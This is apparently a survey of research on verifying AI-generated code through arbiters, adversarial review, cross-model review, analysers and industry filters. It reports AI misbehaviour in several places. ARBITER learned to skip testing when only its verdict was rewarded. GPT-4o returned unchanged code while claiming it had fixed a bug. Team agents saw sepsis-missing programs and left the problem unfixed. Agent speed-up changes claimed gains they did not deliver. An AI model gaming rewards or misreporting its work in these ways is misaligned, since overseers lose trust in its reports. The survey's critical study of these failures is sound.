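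The system assumes that a wrong program passes a valid test 20% of the time, that a correct program passes a wrong test 10% of the time, and that a wrong program passes a wrong test 25% of the time. Let b be the probability that a program is correct. When the program passes a test, the odds that the test is valid are multiplied by

(b + 0.2(1 − b)) / (0.1b + 0.25(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the chance that the program passes if the test is valid, and the bottom is the chance that it passes if the test is wrong. When the program fails the test, the system uses the chances of failure instead.

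In the earlier example, this arithmetic favours the wrong answer. Programs and tests start at a probability of 20%. Each anchor that a program passes multiplies its odds by five, so after the two visible tests A, B and C all stand at 86%. One program passes the test that expects −1 and two fail it, so that test's probability falls to about 3%. Two programs pass the test that expects 0 and one fails it, so that test's probability rises to about 63%. These figures leave out a factor that slows the updates. BACE would therefore follow the majority until another test separated the programs.

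Silva and Perera reduce this risk by keeping at least one program for each pattern of passes and failures, so that programs sharing a common mistake don't crowd out a rare correct one. If only A and B remained, the two rival tests would have equal support and both would stay near 19%.

The evaluation of AdverMCTS covered 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with three runs per model. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, AdverMCTS solved 72.5%, against 67.5% for the best competing method, 57.5% for a single attempt, and 52.1% for AgentCoder, an older system that treats its generated tests as correct. On the 37 hardest problems, rewriting the programs with the anchors alone solved 41.4%. Adding fixed generated tests raised this to 44.1%, and rewriting the tests as well raised it to 49.6%. The results varied by 4 to 8 points between runs, and no experiment isolates the effect of keeping both answers.

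### Asking for an input that breaks the program

Checking the AdverMCTS arbiter's decision requires working out the answer again. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ARBITER, a model trained to back its decisions with evidence. ARBITER reads a task and a single program, and can run its own code. It returns a verdict, an explanation and, if it rejects the program, a short script that prints an input on which the program should fail.

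A separate checker runs the script, confirms that the task allows the input, and compares the program with a trusted solution. A valid input that breaks the program proves that it is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is correct.

Training relied on this check. For a wrong program, the model earned 0.05 points for rejecting it and 0.75 for an input that broke it. When training rewarded only the verdict, the model learned to skip most of the testing, because 85% of the practice programs were wrong. Its tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%.

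| Version of Qwen3.6-35B | Wrong programs broken by a valid input |
|---|---|
| Without tools | 16.1% |
| With tools | 40.6% |
| With tools, after training (ARBITER) | 62.7% |

Only three other models in the comparison did better than ARBITER. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of the programs without any tools, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, broke 51.9%. The hardest set contains 1,046 programs that passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. ARBITER broke 51% of these and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%.

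Deng and colleagues also tested the verdicts on 900 programs for recent contest problems, a third of them correct. Training raised accuracy from 71.4% to 87.4%. Rejecting every program would have scored 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model. On the harder problems, the published rates imply that ARBITER accepted about 11% of the wrong programs and rejected about 23% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 10% of programs were wrong, only about 30% of its rejections would be right, much like the penalties in AdverMCTS.

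Checking the input would remove almost all of these false rejections, but the check needs a trusted solution, which a team writing new code doesn't have. The team can see directly when an input makes the program crash or run too long. If the program prints a wrong answer, somebody still has to work out the right one, though only for that input.

ARBITER's verdicts are useful without the check when the aim is to choose a program. Deng and colleagues had ARBITER judge 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem and picked one at random from those it accepted. This solved 82.6% of problems, compared with 66.2% for a random pick from all 64 and 86.3% for a perfect chooser. CodeT's published score in the same setting is 70.5%, but with a different sample of programs and a different amount of computation.

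### When many trusted solutions exist

Contest sites offer a stronger way to settle disputes, because many people have solved each problem. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues used their solutions to look for faulty programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Five coding agents wrote difficult inputs for 106 problems. Eight accepted human solutions had to agree on the expected output, and simple brute-force programs settled contested cases. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, checked that each input was allowed.

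Inputs from one agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, flagged 729 of 20,375 accepted programs. Xie and colleagues then compared the eight solutions with up to 200 others. For 125 of the flags, the eight were outliers, and 123 of these flags came from a single problem. Another 15 were due to rounding differences. That left 589 programs, or 2.9% of the total, that fail on a valid input even though AtCoder accepted them.

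Checking that inputs followed the problem's rules mattered even more. Across all five agents, Xie and colleagues confirmed that 906 programs were faulty and dropped another 1,094 because every input that had seemed to break them violated those rules. People then reviewed a sample of 203 confirmed findings and overturned none.

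## Adversarial Review: agents that dispute each other's findings

AdverMCTS finds disagreements by running programs and comparing their outputs. An agent can also read a program or patch and list its faults. Reading needs no test inputs and can reveal faults that don't change any output, such as a password left in the code. But the list may be wrong or incomplete, so some systems have additional agents check it before anyone acts on it.

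*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) presents a system of three agents. One writes the code, another reviews it, and a third criticises the review. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

### How the agents settle a review

The main agent writes a first version of the code, and the system freezes it. The reviewer reads the task and the code, then writes a review that either approves the code or asks for changes. A critic reads the task, the code and the review, and checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer revises the review, and the exchange continues for at most five rounds.

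When the reviewer and the critic agree, the main agent edits the code to address their review. The new version goes through the same process, which repeats until the reviewer finds no faults on the first reading and the critic immediately agrees. Qiu and Gill freeze the code so that the agents can't rewrite it while they still disagree about what is wrong.

In an invented example, the main agent writes a leap-year function that omits the rule for years divisible by 400. The reviewer reports only that the function might fail for negative years. The critic objects that the task doesn't mention negative years, and points out that the function wrongly returns "false" for 2000. The reviewer replaces its complaint with the critic's, the critic agrees, and the main agent adds the missing rule. Both approve the next version. No agent has run the function, so the fix depends on the critic working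 out the result for 2000 by reading the code.

### 105 contest problems

Qiu and Gill first compared six methods on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 57 of them rated hard. With no review, the agent writes one program and submits it. In self-review, it criticises its own program and revises it once. With one or two plain reviewers, separate agents read the program, and the main agent revises it once.

The fifth method was *MARS* (2025), an earlier system in which reviewers never talk to each other or to the author. A meta-reviewer reads all the reviews, decides whether to accept the program, and sends the author a single set of suggestions. Qiu and Gill tested a version with three reviewers and at most two rounds.

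| Method | Solved, of 105 | Hard problems solved, of 57 | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 81 (77%) | 35 | 1 |
| Self-review | 81 (77%) | 35 | 1 |
| One reviewer | 81 (77%) | 36 | 2 |
| Two reviewers | 79 (75%) | 34 | 3 |
| MARS | 86 (82%) | 39 | 5 |
| Adversarial Review | 91 (87%) | 43 | 3 |

The paper's text also lists MARS at 85% and 43 hard problems, but its results table lists 82%. The 82% is more likely to be right because it fits the five-point lead that the text reports for Adversarial Review over MARS.

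One or two plain reviewers did no better than no review. Adversarial Review solved ten more problems than the agent without review, but chance could explain some of that. All the methods attempted the same problems, so the comparison depends on the problems that only one of the two methods solved. The gap meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance only if Adversarial Review failed at most five of the 81 problems that the agent solved without review. Qiu and Gill don't report that number.

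The lead over MARS is weaker evidence because it amounts to five problems. Even if Adversarial Review solved every problem that MARS solved, plus those five, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't show that the dispute caused the improvement. The main agent revised its program only once after a plain review, but under Adversarial Review it keeps revising until the reviewer finds nothing wrong on the first reading. The extra revisions might have helped even without a critic. The paper doesn't compare Adversarial Review with a single reviewer given the same number of rounds, which would have tested this.

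### Comparing reviews with human comments

The second experiment scored the reviews themselves, using SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 proposed changes from GitHub and the comments human reviewers left on them. The agents review each change but don't edit it. Another model, GPT-5.2, decides which of their comments match a human reviewer's.

The score is F1, which combines two shares. Precision here is the share of the agents' comments that match a human comment, and recall is the share of the human comments that the agents also made. F1 is their harmonic mean:

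F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose human reviewers left four comments on a change. If an agent leaves ten comments and matches three of the four, its precision is 30%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.43. If it leaves four comments and matches two, its precision and recall are both 50% and its F1 is 0.50. The longer review found more of the faults the humans reported but scored lower because seven of its comments were unmatched.

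| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, original prompts | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review, with a rule about citing code | 0.533 |

The method that did best on the contest problems came last here. F1 measures similarity to human comments, so an agent scores lower for reporting a real bug that the humans missed. But Qiu and Gill read some of the disputes and found that the reviewer and the critic sometimes agreed without good reason.

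### Two false agreements

In one dispute, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful concerns. The critic should have removed the weak findings, but it accepted everything and added a speculative bug of its own. The system turned each item into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 classed three of the five as fabricated. The F1 for this change was 0.25.

In another dispute, the reviewer approved a change with a bug. The critic pointed out the bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the final review left the bug out. Adversarial Review scored 0.29 on this change, while MARS caught the bug and scored 0.67. Reviewers in MARS never see each other's work, so they can't talk each other out of a correct finding.

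Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. It is hard for a developer to spot because two agents reaching the same verdict can look like independent confirmation.

Studies of debate between models have measured the same tendency on maths and multiple-choice questions. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had groups of ten copies of a small open model revise their answers over three rounds. In the most extreme case, agents adopted the group's most common previous answer 85.5% of the time. On one set of maths problems, at least one of ten Ministral agents had the right answer 53% of the time, but the group's vote was right only 21% of the time. The debating groups did not do significantly better than agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's, and those agents used less than half as many tokens.

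Mixing strong and weak models doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), GPT-4o mini debated with two copies of a much weaker model. The majority vote among the three was right on 65.8% of general-knowledge questions before the debate and 58.8% after it. Debate did help some groups, including one of three different models, whose accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same kind of question. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current coding agents.

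### Disagreements that must cite code

Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts and kept the same two agents. The critic had previously had two verdicts to choose from, agree or disagree. The new prompts split disagreement into two kinds:

- The critic disagrees and cites code that contradicts a finding. The reviewer must then revise the finding or drop it.
- The critic doubts a finding but has no code to refute it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

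If the critic agrees, the reviewer must keep every finding unchanged. It must also include any bug the critic adds, which addresses the case where a confident reply caused a real bug to be dropped from the findings.

This raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533. Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on this benchmark and scored them on the same 100 changes, so the gain may be smaller on other changes. They also give no margins of error. If F1 typically varies by 0.2 between changes, each average in the table is uncertain by about 0.04. The 0.03 lead over two plain reviewers could then easily be chance, while the 0.076 gain over the original prompts would be less likely to be.

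### 500 GitHub issues

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Code as the main agent. Claude Code could run code as well as read it. Qiu and Gill gave it the protocol as written instructions and left it to call the reviewer and the critic itself. It had to put its plan through review before writing the patch, and then put the patch through review too. This run used the original prompts, without the rule about citing code.

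| Method | Issues solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No review | 358 (71.6%) |
| MARS | 363 (72.6%) |
| Adversarial Review | 376 (75.2%) |

Adversarial Review solved 18 more issues than the agent without review and 13 more than MARS. But each method ran only once, and the same agent usually gets a different score on a second run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, agent framework and sampling setting on these 500 issues, running each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 1.8 points.

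If scores in Qiu and Gill's experiment have a standard deviation of 1 point, two equally good methods would differ by 3.6 points (18 issues) or more about 1% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points, the chance is about 16%. The 18-issue lead over no review is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. For the 13-issue lead over MARS, the corresponding chances are 7% and 31%. MARS's five-issue lead over no review could easily be due to chance. These estimates assume that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores vary about as much as those of the open models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, most of which solved far fewer issues.

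Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review. Over 500 issues, the extra tokens would have been enough for about 1,750 more attempts by that agent, or nearly 100 for each additional issue solved. The paper doesn't test whether making several attempts and choosing among them would have been a better use of those tokens. That approach gained about nine points in the EGSS study, which used other models.

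### A review that led to a wrong patch

In one Matplotlib issue, clearing a plot also reset the settings that hide some of its axis labels, so hidden labels came back. MARS and the agent without review each wrote a patch of 45 to 50 lines that restored the settings after the reset, and both patches failed the hidden tests. Adversarial Review's reviewer began with the same approach, but the critic's objection led to a final patch of about 20 lines, which stopped the reset from discarding the settings and passed the tests.

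Adversarial Review did worse than the agent without review on an Astropy issue that asked for a "header_rows" option for writing tables in a plain-text format. The agent without review added the option in 24 lines, and its patch passed the hidden tests. With Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user separately called the function for reading tables, and the critic didn't reject the question as outside the issue. The main agent then added a new reading function and removed a fixed setting for the line where the data begin, and the patch failed.

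Qiu and Gill describe this as the protocol's main failure on these issues, because a plausible concern becomes an unnecessary edit. The rule about citing code might not have prevented it, since a reviewer can cite real code for a concern outside the task. The rule would also need to require reviewers to show how the concern relates to the issue.

Such errors matter more when the agent is already good. Without review, the agent solved 358 issues and failed 142. Review produced a net gain of 18, so if it fixed a quarter of the failures, about 36 issues, it must also have broken about 18 of the successes. With these proportions, breaking 1 percent of the working patches cancels out repairing 2.5 percent of the broken ones. Hegde derived the same condition for retries.

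### Does a reviewer from another company help?

The reviewer and the critic in Adversarial Review run on the same model as the author, so all three may misread a task in the same way. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song tested whether a different model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song had the model plant five errors in each, 150 in total, including false facts, contradictions and missing features.

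Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the texts in four ways, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them in two. Each of these ten setups reviewed every text three times, for a total of 900 sessions. A script matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

A single Claude review in a new session, without the conversation in which Claude wrote the text, had an F1 of 28.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Claude's review in the same conversation had the lowest F1, 21.7%, and was the only setup that differed significantly from a Claude review in a new session.

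Pairs of reviews differed more:

| Two reviews of each text | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, found 14 percentage points more errors than two Claude reviews, with a 95% interval of 7 to 22 points. This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because the two models differ. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together, while the Claude review in the mixed pair found 56. The mixed pair found only six more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and that difference is not statistically significant.

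Song acknowledges this confound, and the results for the weaker models are consistent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a different model from the author model, but its F1 was 24.0% or 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request, and both scores are below that of a Claude review in a new session. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found only slightly, from 56.7% to 58.0%.

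The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors together, but they found 85. Programs written by separate models in the repeated Knight–Leveson experiment also had more failures in common than independence would predict, although the cause may differ.

Only a third of the texts were code, and the ranking changed on those. Claude's F1 in a new session was 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials, with an F1 of 42.1% to Claude's 24.5%. Song doesn't give the pairs' results for code alone, so the 56.7% is weak evidence of how many bugs a mixed pair would find in a program.

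The data have further problems, most of which the paper discloses:

- Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not have come from a review at all. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against.
- Fourteen GPT and Gemini sessions crashed or returned unreadable output, and the analysis leaves them out.
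- The results for Claude varied a lot. Its three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors, and mixed pairs 44.7% to 56.7%, so the published comparison uses the top of both ranges.
- Nobody checked the matching script by hand. It can credit a finding for pointing to the right line even if the finding describes a different fault.
- Twenty of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, while the descriptions of the errors were in Korean. The script compares words, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings and made the mixed pair look better.

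About seven in ten findings by Claude and GPT-5.4 matched no planted error. Some may be real errors, but a developer would have to read them all to find out.

### CodeX-Verify: four analysers and many false rejections

Another way to make reviewers differ is to give each one a different kind of fault to look for. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) describes CodeX-Verify, which has four "agents" that check correctness, security, performance and style. They are static analysers, which apply fixed rules to code without running it, and they use no language model. The security analyser looks for patterns such as a password written in the code, and the performance analyser counts nested loops. The system combines their results into a verdict of pass, warning or fail. One serious security finding is enough for a fail, but it usually takes two serious correctness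 problems.

Rajan tested it on 99 short samples, 29 written by hand to imitate known failures and 70 written by Claude.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 71 wrong samples | 54 | 17 |
| 28 correct samples | 14 | 14 |

CodeX-Verify caught 76.1% of the incorrect samples but also rejected 50% of the correct ones. Its precision was as high as 79% only because 72% of the samples were incorrect. Rejecting every sample would have given a precision of 72% and classified 71 of the 99 samples correctly, compared with 68 for CodeX-Verify. If only 10% of the samples were incorrect and the two rates stayed the same, about six out of seven rejections would be of correct code.

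Most of the 14 false rejections came from rules about good practice. Six were for missing error handling, four for not covering enough edge cases and three for importing "os", a standard Python module that can run system commands. Rajan defends these rules as sensible for companies that put security first, and reports that loosening them until they rejected only 20% of correct samples lowered the catch rate to 42%. Meta Prompt Testing, which rewords the request, generates several programs and compares their outputs, has a published catch rate of 75% and a false-rejection rate of 8.6%. That result comes from HumanEval problems, so the two systems weren't tested on the same code.

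The paper's main claim is that four analysers are 39.7 percentage points more accurate than one. This figure comes from the 29 handwritten samples, 24 of which were wrong. The accuracy for one analyser is an average of all four, but on their own the performance and style analysers rejected no samples and the security analyser rejected one. The correctness analyser alone classified 22 of the 29 samples correctly, compared with 21 for the full system. The best pair, correctness and performance, classified 23 correctly.

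Rajan proves that combining analysers gives more information about whether code is wrong if each finds something the others don't. The analysers' scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 to 0.25, which Rajan takes as a sign that they detect different bugs. But the correlation would also be weak if an analyser reacted to features unrelated to bugs. More information also doesn't guarantee better verdicts, because those depend on how the system combines the findings.

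CodeX-Verify also judged 300 patches that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for GitHub issues. It failed 216, gave 69 a warning, passed six and couldn't process the other nine. Nobody established which patches were correct, but if half were, it must have failed at least 66 of the 150 correct patches.

### Why teams of agents check less

Reviewers can also miss a fault because none of them treats finding it as its job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where people are less likely to act on a problem when others who could act are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of Claude agents in November 2026.

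In one of their tasks, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the fewest needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose how many patients to put at risk to save money.

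In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. Every agent in a run used the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

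Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other's work, and a project manager who reviewed everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Every review still covered one module at a time, and a module can do exactly what its description asks even when the finished program sends sick patients home.

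Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether it had seen the program miss sick patients, and whether it had then tried to fix this. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem and left it to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing.

Some other changes to the teams did help:

| Setup | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with a plain team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
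|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 points | 62% |

One of the eight coders is the safety lead, who is responsible for the whole system and is allowed to change any file. The safety document is a specification that the project manager writes before dividing up the work. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each agent more cautious in its own module. Adding both the lead and the document was the only change that reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

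The last column comes from a regression on 1,054 runs. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced a single agent's advantage over a plain team from 24.1 points to 3.9. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the setups but not the behaviours, so the shares show an association and don't prove that checking less caused the lower scores.

The evidence was weaker on their other programming task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers. Teams did worse than single agents by 3 to 17 points. Combining the safety lead and the document again helped most, while a lead without a document improved the recommender by only 1.5 points. The three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result was not statistically significant. On average, agents noticed the harm in only 7% of the plain teams' runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis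 task.

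## Real projects: what passes the checks and is merged

Researchers could score most of the checks described so far against hidden tests, a trusted solution or a list of planted errors. A team working on its own software has none of these. It runs the project's existing tests, perhaps adds an AI reviewer, and then someone decides whether to merge the change. Two studies from 2026 looked for errors that this process had let through, and engineers at Google, Meta and Cursor have described the filters they apply before AI output reaches their developers.

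### The project's own tests

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, had language models attempt 212 changes that developers had already made to eight open-source C projects, such as the video library FFmpeg. The changes were 187 bug fixes and 25 small new features, each confined to one function. Each model got the old source file, the function's name and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers ran each project's test suite on the models' patches. Two PhD students then checked every patch by hand, comparing it with the developer's version and tracing inputs that had triggered the bug.

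The models are weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder, are small enough to run on a laptop. Unlike current coding agents, none of them could explore the project or run its tests.

| Model | Passed the tests, of 157 changes with tests | Judged correct, all 212 changes | Judged correct, without Vsftpd | Passed but wrong, at least |
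|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 69 | 60 | 64 (52%) |
| Ministral 3 | 84 | 34 | 30 | 54 (64%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 48 | 43 | 34 (44%) |

The last column is a minimum. The file server Vsftpd has no tests, so at most 60 of GPT-4o's 124 passing patches can be correct. Even if every patch that failed a test was wrong, the tests caught at most 23% of GPT-4o's wrong patches that compiled, and at most 38% for the other two models. The tests did worst on FFmpeg, where GPT-4o's code passed on all 56 changes that had tests, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct.

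The suites did so badly because they mostly checked that old features still worked. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so a model can pass the suite by changing nothing. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged 15 times, Ministral 3 did so 26 times and Qwen3-Coder 47 times. When a hash table in the library Collections-C could crash on an empty key, GPT-4o returned all three affected functions unchanged and said it had fixed the bug. SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem by including only issues whose developers wrote a test for the fix.

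Other patches fixed only part of the problem. A memory leak in the library libhl needed a correction in two places, and GPT-4o made only one. The largest group, 76 of GPT-4o's 212 patches, changed the code without solving the problem. These counts include patches that failed the tests. The tests were more useful when a model broke something. GPT-4o deleted three unrelated cases from the parser generator packcc, and the test suite failed.

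The students may have made mistakes too. They judged ten of GPT-4o's patches for the parser generator Bison correct, but only five had passed the tests and at most four had no tests to run, so at least one of the ten had failed a test or had not compiled.

Newer agents write fewer wrong patches, but they still work in projects whose tests don't run much of the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,882 pull requests from coding agents. In that study, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines the agents added in Java and 27.0% in Python. When agents changed both code and tests, only 36% of the Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones had agent tests that increased the share of added lines run.

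### Merged speed-ups that aren't faster

Tests can run every changed line without checking whether the change achieved its purpose. For example, a change meant to make code faster should not alter its outputs, so an ordinary test passes before and after the change, whether or not the code got faster.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 such changes that six coding agents, including Copilot, Codex, Devin and Claude Code, had proposed to 582 public projects up to October 2025. The projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 they had decided on. In September 2026, the researchers reported rebuilding 30 of the merged changes and timing the old and new versions side by side, with 12 runs of each version at each of three workload sizes. They counted a change as delivering a speed-up if the new version was at least 5% faster on the largest workload, by a statistically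 clear margin, and matched any speed-up claimed in the change's description.

Eighteen of the 30 merged changes achieved the speed-up they claimed, and three were faster but by less than claimed. Six showed no significant gain and three were slower, a failure rate of 9 in 30. The rate among all merged speed-ups may be lower, because Qi and colleagues picked changes that they could build and time in isolation, which favours small ones, whose gains vanish easily.

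The tests that came with these changes could rarely have shown whether the code had become faster. The researchers could run the tests for 28 of the changes on the old, slow code, and the tests for 17 of those passed. Only two of the 30 changes had a test that failed on the old code because it was slow. Among all the proposed changes, 37% touched a test file, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

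A performance test can also be too lenient to catch large slowdowns. In a proposal for the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allows 100 milliseconds for a function to process 100 file paths. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

The measured effect of a change also depends on the workload. One change to the Java library java-util replaced a plain scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new version was 9% slower with four keys, the number used in the change's own test, but 4.8 times faster with 600.

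The same change introduced a bug, because the new search misses a key if the keys were inserted in descending order. Qi and colleagues found it by generating tests for every changed line and comparing the outputs of the old and new versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 changes. The difference was intended or harmless in ten, but the other 14 changed the code's behavior in a way their descriptions didn't mention. Ten of those 14 failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. In one, a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

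This is a disagreement check that uses the old version as the second program. It suits speed-ups unusually well because almost any difference in output is suspicious. It would be much less useful for a bug fix, which is supposed to change the output.

The people merging these changes often didn't look closely. People who merged changes from agents they were running themselves usually did so within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no written comments. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js, for example, merged a Codex change after four minutes. The change was meant to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it, but the code never filled in the field it used to recognise the stored data, so the library kept recomputing the spectrogram from decoded audio.

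### Google's two filters

Google has an agent that writes patches for reported bugs, but most of its patches for bugs reported by people are wrong. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) put one filter before the agent and one after it.

The first filter, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads only the bug report and predicts whether the agent will succeed. If the model gives "success" a probability below 0.5, the agent doesn't try. The second filter first discards finished patches that break the build or fail existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes what a good fix should do, based on the bug report and the original version of the files the patch edited. In a second call, it answers yes or no to whether the patch matches this description. If the answer is yes, the probabilities of the words in that answer serve as a confidence score, and the system can show developers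 only the highest-scoring patches.

Cambronero and colleagues tested this on 174 old bugs, each with a hidden test.

| Filters in use | Bugs left | Chance that a patch shown passes the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
| Bug filter and a yes from the patch filter | 33 | 29% |
| Same, top quarter of patch scores | 25 | 35% |
| Same, top tenth of patch scores | 12 | 53% |

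A developer would read about nine patches for each good one without filters, and about two with the strictest setting. The 53% is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 bugs. Cambronero and colleagues also didn't measure how long developers spent on the patches.

The filters also discarded many fixable bugs and correct patches. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of 20 attempts, but the bug filter kept only about 17 of those 47. Among patches that had passed the build and the existing tests, the patch filter's yes-or-no verdict rejected 58% of the wrong ones and 24% of the correct ones. Of the patches it rejected, 91% were wrong, compared with 81% of all the patches it judged. At the strictest setting, a correct patch had a 16% chance of reaching a developer.

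Like the agent, the patch filter can misread a report. One report was a request for a different number format in a specific situation. The model's description of a good fix included the right function but didn't limit the change to that situation, so the filter accepted a patch that changed the format everywhere.

Google also used the patch filter in a live deployment on 198 automatically reported crashes. Code owners, or the researchers if no owner had reviewed a patch, judged 38% of the patches that passed the build and test checks to be acceptable. The share was 62% among patches the filter scored in the top tenth. Filtering helped less when a bug came with a test that reproduced it. For 50 such bugs, a random patch that passed the test was correct half the time, and the strictest filter raised this to 62%. Showing developers four passing patches gave a 74% chance that at least one was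 correct, but someone then had to read all four.

### Tests that are meant to fail at Meta

Meta's engineers use tests to warn about code changes that a developer has just proposed. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a test that passes on the old code but fails on the new code. Such a test shows that the change altered the code's behavior, and a person then has to decide whether the developer intended that.

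The system runs overnight on changes that another model has marked as risky. In the simpler of its two methods, a language model treats the change as a planted bug and writes a test to detect it. In the other, the model infers what the developer was trying to do and lists ways it could go wrong. It then plants each error in the old code and writes tests that catch them. Finally, the system runs these tests on the real change. The second method raised an alarm for 7.9% of changes and the first for 4.0%. Tests that a model wrote without seeing the change raised alarms for 1.6% to 3.6%.

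Most alarms are false because the expected output comes from the old version, and developers usually change code to change what it does. Some tests are also faulty, for example because they imitate another part of the system incorrectly. Meta filters the alarms with fixed rules that detect such patterns and a panel of language models that judge whether the change in behaviour looks accidental.

The panel's verdicts cut the number of alarms that people had to review by about 70%. When the panel labelled an alarm false, it was right more than 98% of the time, but Becker and colleagues point out that nearly all the alarms were false anyway. They consider the reduction in review work more meaningful, and believe that no real bugs were missed because of it.

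In September and October 2025, after these checks and a human review, the team asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight each said the change was a real bug, which is a precision of 19.5%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 10% and 34%. Four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Nobody knows how many bugs the system missed, so its catch rate can't be calculated.

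### Voting among review passes at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, sells an AI reviewer called Bugbot that comments on pull requests. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how the first commercial version worked. A model reviewed each change eight times, with the parts of the change in a different order each time. The system grouped similar findings, dropped any that appeared in only one review, and sent the rest to another model to filter out false alarms. Kaplan calls this majority voting, although a finding needed to appear in only two of the eight reviews to reach the second model.

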